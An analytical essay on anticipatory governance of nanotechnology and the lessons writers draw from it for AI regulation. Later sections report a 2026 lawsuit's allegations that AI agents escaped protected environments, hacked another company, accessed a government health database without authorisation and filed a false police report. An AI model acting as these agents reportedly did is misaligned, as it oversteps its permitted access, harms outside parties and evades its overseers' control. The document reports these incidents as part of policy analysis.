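Older forms of technology assessment had mostly advised legislators on how to respond to technologies already in development. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratories from the outset. They would study comparable technologies from the past, map who was researching what, track public attitudes, and bring scientists and lay people together to discuss scenarios. One example was an idea for releasing tiny porous crystals into the air to trap pollutants. People might well fear inhaling the crystals, and chemists could learn this while still choosing a design. Their central hypothesis was that such discussions would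 change what researchers decided to work on.

In 2002 the pair wrote that technological change was too unpredictable for "anticipatory governance". Guston later distinguished anticipation from prediction and adopted the phrase as the name of his own programme. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010), he defined it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies while they can still be managed. He kept almost the same definition in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014).

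The programme has three parts: foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social science into laboratory work. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) argued that the three have to operate together, with the public discussing the scenarios and laboratories taking the public's values into account. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin (2014) quotes their stated aim, to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues presented by emerging technologies".

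### The experiment in Arizona

The National Science Foundation paid for a trial of these ideas after the 2003 Act required the US programme to address social concerns. The foundation had planned a single centre costing about $13 million but split the money, and Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. To fit the smaller budget, the university's Center for Nanotechnology in Society dropped two planned research themes, one of them environmental health and safety.

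As an exercise in foresight, the centre ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was designing a tabletop device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Guston, who directed the centre, reports that the workshop changed the focus of the laboratory's research. He and Sarewitz had predicted such an effect, but he does not describe the change, and this is a single case reported by the workshop's organisers.

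The centre's largest engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe how 74 people at six sites read a 61-page briefing, met for two weekends and questioned experts online in nine two-hour sessions. The group at each site then wrote its own recommendations. All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective, and five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 per cent before the forum to 66 per cent afterwards.

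That drop amounts to about a dozen people. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, notes that the organisers could not select participants at random and had no comparison group, so other influences may have contributed to the drop. Only 9 per cent of those selected were Republicans. He found that participants learned a good deal and came to trust others more, but he was not convinced that such forums are better than cheaper ways of informing people.

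The centre pursued integration by sending social scientists into laboratories for twelve weeks at a time. They watched researchers at work and discussed their observations with them as decisions came up. *Sociotechnical integration research*, a summary of the project, lists studies in more than two dozen laboratories on three continents and reports that some researchers changed their practices and research directions. One scientist, quoted in the grant summary on Grantome, suggested building the method into every doctoral project.

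Rejeski thought this was better than leaving scientists without such feedback, but he saw a conflict of interest. Scientists and the social scientists observing them are often funded by the same grant, which gives the observers a reason not to make trouble. Most of the favourable evidence also comes from the people who ran the project. It supports the conclusion that a visitor who asks questions can change what happens in a laboratory, but the Arizona centre did not have the means to test whether a society can steer a whole technology this way.

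Few people have tried early governance with other technologies. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found that the attempts for self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon storage were one-off public consultations rather than whole systems of governance.

### Taking the public upstream

In Britain the same impulse was called upstream engagement, meaning public discussion of a technology early enough to influence its development. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for it in *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos. They said officials usually consulted the public downstream, when products were nearly ready and the only question left was whether they were safe. They saw the controversy over genetically modified food as a result of this approach. People also wanted to know why anyone needed the technology, who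 would control it, who would benefit and whether those people could be trusted. Wilsdon and Willis thought nanotechnology was still young enough for such questions to make a difference.

Guston and Sarewitz had already noticed a drawback to discussing a technology that early. People tend to mobilise after it reaches the market, and before then the subject may be too abstract to interest non-experts.

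A more damaging objection is that the dialogues rarely changed decisions. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that engagement remained marginal while governments and funders made the important commitments elsewhere, often at an even earlier stage. The British "people's inquiry" and NanoJury had this problem, and so did the American forum. Its recruiters told applicants they would be advising policy makers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* records that no formal link connected the recommendations to anyone's decisions. Guston himself asked who would run such a forum with the goal of directly influencing policy.

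There was at least one exception. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held a public dialogue on medical nanotechnology before it called for research proposals, and used the results to help decide what to fund. Unlike the bodies behind most other dialogues, the council controlled the money and had not yet committed it.

### How promises invite fear

In "Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology" (2007), Cynthia Selin, who worked at the Arizona centre, observed that a definition based on size alone had little appeal, and that extravagant promises provided it. Claims about the future gave researchers legitimacy and helped determine whose work counted as nanotechnology. As the field grew, its leaders shifted the word's meaning towards current work, where they could show results.

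Such promises help to raise money, but they also make alarming predictions more believable, because a technology that will remake the world may remake it badly. The US government's 1999 brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which is close to Drexler's description of an assembler. Officials who had promoted the field in this way could not easily answer Joy by saying that it amounted only to better coatings. In 2010 Guston wrote that the products on sale showed little of the revolutionary potential used to justify most of the investment.

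The need for funding also affected how scientists spoke about ordinary hazards. According to a historical account quoted by Rejeski, Smalley played down early concern about nanotubes because he feared it would weaken support for the field. His attack on assemblers protected the same funding, though that doesn't affect whether his chemistry was right.

Sarah Kaplan, who studies business strategy, and Joanna Radin, a historian of science, examined how the Drexler–Smalley dispute took the form it did. Their article, "Bounding an emerging technology" (2011), concentrates on what they call para-scientific media, which are publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News* that have close ties to scientific journals but also address other readers. Kaplan and Radin found that these outlets recruited the two men into a point-and-counterpoint format, which reduced a complicated set of uncertainties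 to two fixed positions, that assemblers were coming or that they were impossible. The format left no room for a more guarded view like the one the National Research Council took in 2006.

### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Risk framing means choosing which danger to attribute to a technology and which comparison to use to explain it. Many scientists hoped balanced information would correct a bad frame. They found some encouragement in polls, which showed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it.

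Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested this hope in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They questioned about 1,850 American adults, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. One group gave its opinion without being given any information. The other first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. The researchers also measured each person's cultural outlook on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

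Among people who had read nothing, outlook made no significant difference. The two paragraphs pushed readers in opposite directions. More than four in five of the hierarchical individualists who read them thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with fewer than one in four of the egalitarian communitarians. Kahan and colleagues also found that people already familiar with nanotechnology tended to think other technologies were safe. A liking for technology had probably led them to read about nanotechnology, rather than the reverse. This is another reason to be cautious about the British survey of 2004.

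The experiment recorded immediate reactions to a brief text, and a month of discussion might have a different effect. The citizens' forum cannot show whether it does, because it included so few Republicans that a split of this kind would have been hard to see.

If the result holds outside the laboratory, it weakens the idea that the grey-goo scare was a misunderstanding that clearer explanation could have corrected. In that case, organisers of upstream engagement may also create new disagreement by supplying balanced briefings. This would disappoint anyone who expected early dialogue to prevent conflict, but it would not make the exercise a failure, since people with different values can reasonably disagree about a technology.

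### How much attention a possibility deserves

In "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, criticized how ethicists framed nanotechnology. He described an argument that *if* some technology could one day transform human bodies or minds, *then* we must deal with the consequences now. This treats a merely imaginable technology as one that is on its way, without evidence that it will arrive. Nordmann added that ethical concern is scarce, and that attention spent on incredible futures is lost to developments already under way.

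Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She agreed that ethical attention is limited but denied that likelihood alone should decide where it goes. An improbable outcome can still deserve thought if it would be serious enough, just as people insure against fires they do not expect. Ruling out speculative cases in advance could therefore also waste attention by directing it to likely but trivial problems.

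Nordmann is right that possibilities come to be treated as certainties, and the newspaper coverage of grey goo is a good example. His argument about scarcity is weaker. Freitas's 2000 analysis took only one researcher, and it usefully showed that, on his assumptions, replicators that spread quickly would give off enough heat for monitors to detect them. Without some work of this kind, nobody could have known what to watch for. But Roache's principle gives no guidance on when to stop. After Freitas's analysis, regulators would have learned less from another year of debate about grey goo than from a year of tests on nanotubes.

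Nordmann later made this argument against anticipatory governance, questioning whether people need any knowledge of what might happen in order to prepare. The philosopher Urueña (2022) tested Nordmann's criticisms against four kinds of anticipation and concluded that Nordmann had overlooked how much the practices differ. In Guston's scenario workshops, for example, participants compare several plausible futures without forecasting any of them.

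### Lessons from earlier technologies

In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), the lawyers Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott drew five lessons from the history of regulating nuclear power, gene therapy, genetically modified food and other technologies.

The researchers began with public trust, which is easier to lose than to earn. British officials had assured the public that mad cow disease could not spread to people, and their credibility suffered lasting damage when people began to die from it. Surveys suggested that Americans would trust nanotechnology only if the government regulated it, so the researchers valued regulation partly for the confidence it creates.

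Their next lesson, as they admitted, is in tension with the previous one. Regulators should not burden a new technology more than the old one it replaces unless they have evidence that it is riskier. They cited a German bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano". In 2006 dozens of users complained of breathing problems, several went to hospital, and campaigners called for a worldwide moratorium. Interest faded after the government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, even though the victims were just as ill.

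The case shows a double standard. But a regulator who must wait for evidence of extra risk needs someone to fund the research, and the British government had been reluctant to fund it.

Marchant and colleagues also wanted rules that could change as fast as the technology. They suggested laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory reviews at fixed intervals, and agreements like those in the Netherlands, where each company negotiates its environmental duties with regulators. The Royal Society's experience after 2006 suggests that reviews alone may not be enough.

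Another lesson was that regulators often have no power to consider moral objections. When thousands of people wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about meat and milk from cloned animals, the agency answered that ethics was outside its remit. This was legally correct, but in one poll 63 per cent of respondents wanted regulators to weigh such concerns. The researchers proposed an ethics committee to advise each agency. They did not want officials themselves to rule on morality, partly because the rulings might change with each administration.

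Finally, Marchant and colleagues urged governments to start coordinating internationally before national rules became hard to change, beginning with a loose framework agreement. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that national regulation must come first, but they pointed to genetically modified food, where Europe and the United States had adopted conflicting rules and neither would back down. For nanomaterials, governments now share test methods, but they have not agreed on what companies must report, label or prove.

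## How the nanotechnology record is used in arguments about AI

Marchant and colleagues looked to older technologies for guidance on nanotechnology, and writers on AI now look to nanotechnology in the same way. In *Take a Little Risk?*, Patrick McCray, a historian at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his doctoral student Roger Eardley-Pryor studied how experts used such comparisons in the nanotechnology debate. McCray also drew on their research in two blog posts. In the second, *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, he found that each analogy rested on a different definition of nanotechnology and suggested a different remedy. People who thought of it as a new material compared it with asbestos and asked for toxicology studies. People who feared an invisible global threat compared it with nuclear fallout, and one congressman cited the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear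 tests. People who thought of it as a set of laboratory techniques preferred the comparison with recombinant DNA, which American scientists had brought under guidelines rather than laws.

The comparison between nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which officials favoured most, was one of the weaker ones. McCray pointed out that genetic engineering had critics from the start and that the big agricultural companies prospered anyway. He concluded that no single analogy fits every case. The same caution applies to four lessons that writers have drawn from nanotechnology for AI.

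### Engaging widely and early

Maynard, who complained in 2009 that the British academies' advice had still not been acted on, later gave a more positive account of the period. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, he and Sean Dudley, a colleague at Arizona State University, called nanotechnology the AI of its time. They argued that it had avoided a backlash because its leaders listened to activists, social scientists and other non-specialists. This led to partnerships, agreed standards and the OECD's safety work. Maynard and Dudley thought AI was far more closed, with the White House consulting chief executives and the Senate preferring technical witnesses. They wrote that outsiders can often understand a technology's implications even if they don't follow its details.

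Nanotechnology might have avoided a public backlash anyway. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Maynard said that most of the time the public "actually don't care about these things", though he called genetically modified organisms a very distinct exception. Hilary Sutcliffe, who worked on nanotechnology governance at SocietyInside, reached a similar view in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017). She reported that compulsory "nano" labels had apparently made no difference to cosmetics sales in the European Union.

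The public dialogues are also unlikely to have caused the calm, since they reached few people and rarely changed a decision. Cooperation did produce standards and test methods, but it was mostly among agencies, companies and scientists. Maynard helped lead some of that work, so he is not a neutral judge of what it achieved.

Maynard makes a better argument for openness in his podcast interview, and it does not depend on nanotechnology. Some AI researchers had told him that they worried about the risks but feared restrictions if they told the public. He answered that people get angry when they learn of a danger afterwards, and that developers can change course more easily if they hear objections early. This matters more for AI because the public is no longer indifferent. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Democrats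 who won back Congress in November 2026 were stressing the need to regulate AI.

### A divided community of experts

Researchers who worry about AI have often split into two loose camps, one focused on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, the other on what much more capable systems might do. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned that if the camps quarrel in public, policymakers will treat them as rival interest groups and both will lose influence. They cited the Drexler–Smalley debate as a missed opportunity for experts to press together for responsible development. They contrasted it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and with scientists' united opposition to missile defences, which helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

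Stix and Maas propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who cannot settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. The two AI camps could likewise support the same policy for different reasons.

Stix and Maas's proposal is sensible, but nanotechnology gives it little support. They rely on Kaplan and Radin for evidence that the debate did damage. Kaplan and Radin showed how magazines hardened the dispute, but it is much less clear that policy suffered. The 2003 Act, with its provisions on ethics and safety, became law in the same month that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange. Rules for nanomaterials came slowly afterwards because regulators lacked data, test methods and money, and an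 agreement between the two camps of chemists would not have provided them.

The ETC Group is a closer parallel to the AI debate over near-term and long-term risks than Drexler and Smalley are. Smalley had played down the hazards of nanotubes, so he did not represent concern about near-term risks. The ETC Group's 2003 report put nanoparticles, a near-term risk, and assemblers, a long-term one, into the same campaign. Combining them brought attention to nanoparticles, but it also let newspapers write about the assemblers.

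A coalition of this kind now exists for AI. In November 2026 four American nonprofits, among them the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued five AI developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with recent cyberattacks by AI systems, and the plaintiffs also warn of products that "could kill us all". Even if the two worried camps agreed, the accelerationists would still oppose them. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe this third group as wanting to develop AI with as few restraints as possible.

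### Rules for uses or for the technology

Sutcliffe thought regulators had lost time by treating nanotechnology as one thing. Scientists and governments had promoted it as a brand to attract money, and discussions of risk then focused on nanotechnology as a whole instead of how particular materials behaved. A Greenpeace campaigner told her, "We probably lost ten years because of this." The usual definition of a nanomaterial, a material with features smaller than 100 nanometres, is a poor guide to its danger. AI law has used a similar shortcut. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that measures the scale of training and only indirectly the danger.

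Microsoft has taken up the case for looking at particular uses. In June 2025 its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* introduced eight case studies by outside experts. In the one on nanoscience, Jennifer Dionne, a materials scientist at Stanford University, describes uses as different as targeted drugs, battery materials, building components and food packaging. People are exposed to the particles differently in each, so the risk differs too. Microsoft concluded that risk thresholds for a general-purpose technology are hard to set in the abstract, and that risks become easier to assess once somebody applies the technology to a specific task.

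Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how AI is regulated. Rules for particular uses put more of the burden on the hospitals, banks and other organisations that apply a model, and less on the company that built it. But Microsoft did not ask for use-specific rules alone. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior policy director there, said on the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* in July 2025 that testers must "certainly" examine both the model and the product built on it.

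Regulators of nanomaterials also ended up regulating both products and substances. The EU requires labels on particular kinds of product, such as cosmetics, but its chemicals law covers a substance across many uses. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency must review new nanoscale chemicals before they enter the market. Regulating the substance is practical because a manufacturer may sell the same powder to makers of paint, tyres and sunscreen, and a single study of its effects on the lungs is useful to all of them.

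The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2008), an American campaign group, complained that promoters called nanotechnology revolutionary when they spoke to investors and incremental when they spoke to regulators. AI companies are also tempted to describe their technology differently to these two audiences.

The case for regulating the general technology is stronger for AI than it was for nanoparticles. Nanoparticles in a jar do nothing until somebody opens it, whereas AI agents carry out tasks on their own. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI reportedly did not notice for days. A rule about AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, had anticipated this kind of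 problem. It proposed that regulators identify the risks of the next generation of systems and make developers address them before taking dangerous steps, while sparing small and predictable models.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Nordmann's complaint, that speculation uses up attention which present problems need, has become a common argument about AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on the public assessment of risk, takes issue with a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.)

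In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turn companies and legislators towards the future, and each of these effects is supposed to draw effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubted the causal links. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More money could also pay for work on present harms.

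Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether catastrophe narratives distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, different groups read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a disaster, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

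*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments, which measure readers' opinions after five headlines, leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The history of nanotechnology offers some evidence on these questions.

When the US nanotechnology initiative began, few policymakers had raised environmental concerns, and the Environmental Protection Agency received less than 1 per cent of the initiative's 2001 budget. By 2003 officials could not ignore these concerns. McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, credits the change to Joy's essay, Crichton's novel and the ETC Group's campaign, none of which came from a laboratory. On this account, fear of imaginary machines helped to make officials consider the environmental risks of real nanoparticles.

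The timing supports him. Coles's 1992 warning about nanotubes drew little response, whereas the British government commissioned its inquiry within months of the grey-goo headlines. But officials also feared repeating the fight over genetically modified food, and that fear might have been enough to prompt the inquiry. The inquiry still covered nanoparticles despite the attention to grey goo. That attention did not bring much money, though, and Britain still refused to fund the safety centre, for reasons unrelated to assemblers.

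### Grey goo never came

The academies set grey goo aside in 2004 because nobody had any idea how to build the machines. That reason does not apply to AI, which companies already build, so the fact that grey goo never appeared does not show that fears of an AI catastrophe are empty.

No self-copying nanomachine exists even now. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* explains that today's tiny robots run on magnetic fields, light, ultrasound or chemical fuel, and cannot gather their own materials or reproduce. The most feared form of AI, a superintelligence that surpasses people at almost everything and escapes their control, does not exist either, but less capable systems that act without permission do. Swenson reports that one of OpenAI's systems hacked another AI company in July 2026. The complaint also lists an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian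 government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

These incidents were far from catastrophic, and they do not by themselves show a risk of human extinction. But they give engineers small failures to learn from, which were not available for the defences against grey goo that Kurzweil hoped for.

Funding for nanotechnology and AI also went to different things. US agencies had spent $40 billion on nanotechnology by 2023, mostly on chemistry, materials and devices. Hardly anyone had a commercial reason to build a free-living replicator, and Drexler had dropped the idea from his plans by 2004. Generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in 2023 alone, according to figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite. Its developers, including a company in the lawsuit named SpaceX Super Intelligence, openly pursue the capability that critics fear.

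Disagreement among experts about AI differs from chemists' disagreement with Drexler. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He found that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including part of Joy's essay, but none of the texts clearly changed participants' opinions.

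Leading developers have also issued warnings. Swenson reports that some AI chief executives support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. Sceptics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru distrust people who first praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. Such warnings may make a product sound powerful, but they also have a drawback for developers, because the plaintiffs are now using them in court. Smalley, by contrast, had reason to play down the risks, because alarm about nanotubes threatened his field's funding.

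AI has also advanced much faster than molecular manufacturing did. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and less than four years later its agents were breaking into other companies' systems. The EU has rules for general-purpose models, but by November 2026 Congress had stopped short of regulating AI, and President Trump had mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing the American position as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". AI regulators, unlike those of 2004, have systems and companies to inspect, so the academies' reason for waiting does not apply to AI, however likely a catastrophe may be.

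### Calls for a halt

Joy wanted scientists to give up certain kinds of knowledge in three fields. Present-day proposals are narrower. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Hinton and Bengio signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The ban would still allow people to study AI and build less capable systems. Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, it is closer to the ETC Group's moratorium than to Joy's relinquishment.

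The plaintiffs in the November 2026 lawsuit want a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit targets the most advanced systems. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and the use of AI systems to improve themselves. The day after the filing, no company had replied and no court had ruled on the allegations.

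More's old objection to partial renunciation applies here. A California court could bind five companies, but their foreign competitors could continue, and Trump has defended rapid development as a way to stay ahead of China.

Verification looks easier for AI than for the technologies Joy feared, which he expected to require only knowledge. Training the most advanced AI also takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find. Verification becomes harder once training ends, because people can copy a finished model like any other file.

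The nanotechnology record contains no successful halt to imitate. Governments never adopted the ETC Group's moratorium, and Britain relied on voluntary restraint instead of imposing even a narrow ban on releasing free nanoparticles. Biologists did pause some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, but they controlled the laboratories themselves and agreed to stop.

### Anticipating AI in Europe

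Other researchers have applied anticipatory governance to AI without asking for a halt. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements about policy. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

About 86 per cent of participants thought strong global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Some 81 per cent expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Four in five opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself. Participants considered model development and the later use of AI about equally important to regulate, which supports Microsoft's "both" more than rules for uses alone.

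Eighty-four per cent of respondents rated money and staff for enforcement as important to keeping the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes. Fewer said the same of a definition of AI broad enough to cover future techniques. Britain's experience with nanomaterials supports this ranking, since its regulators reviewed their rules and then lacked the research to apply them.

The study gathered foresight from specialists but did not involve the public or work inside laboratories, so it covers only part of what Guston meant by anticipatory governance. At most two participants in either round came from industry, which may help explain the low opinion of self-regulation. Many participants wanted citizens to have a larger role, but they put citizen participation last when they had to rank their priorities.
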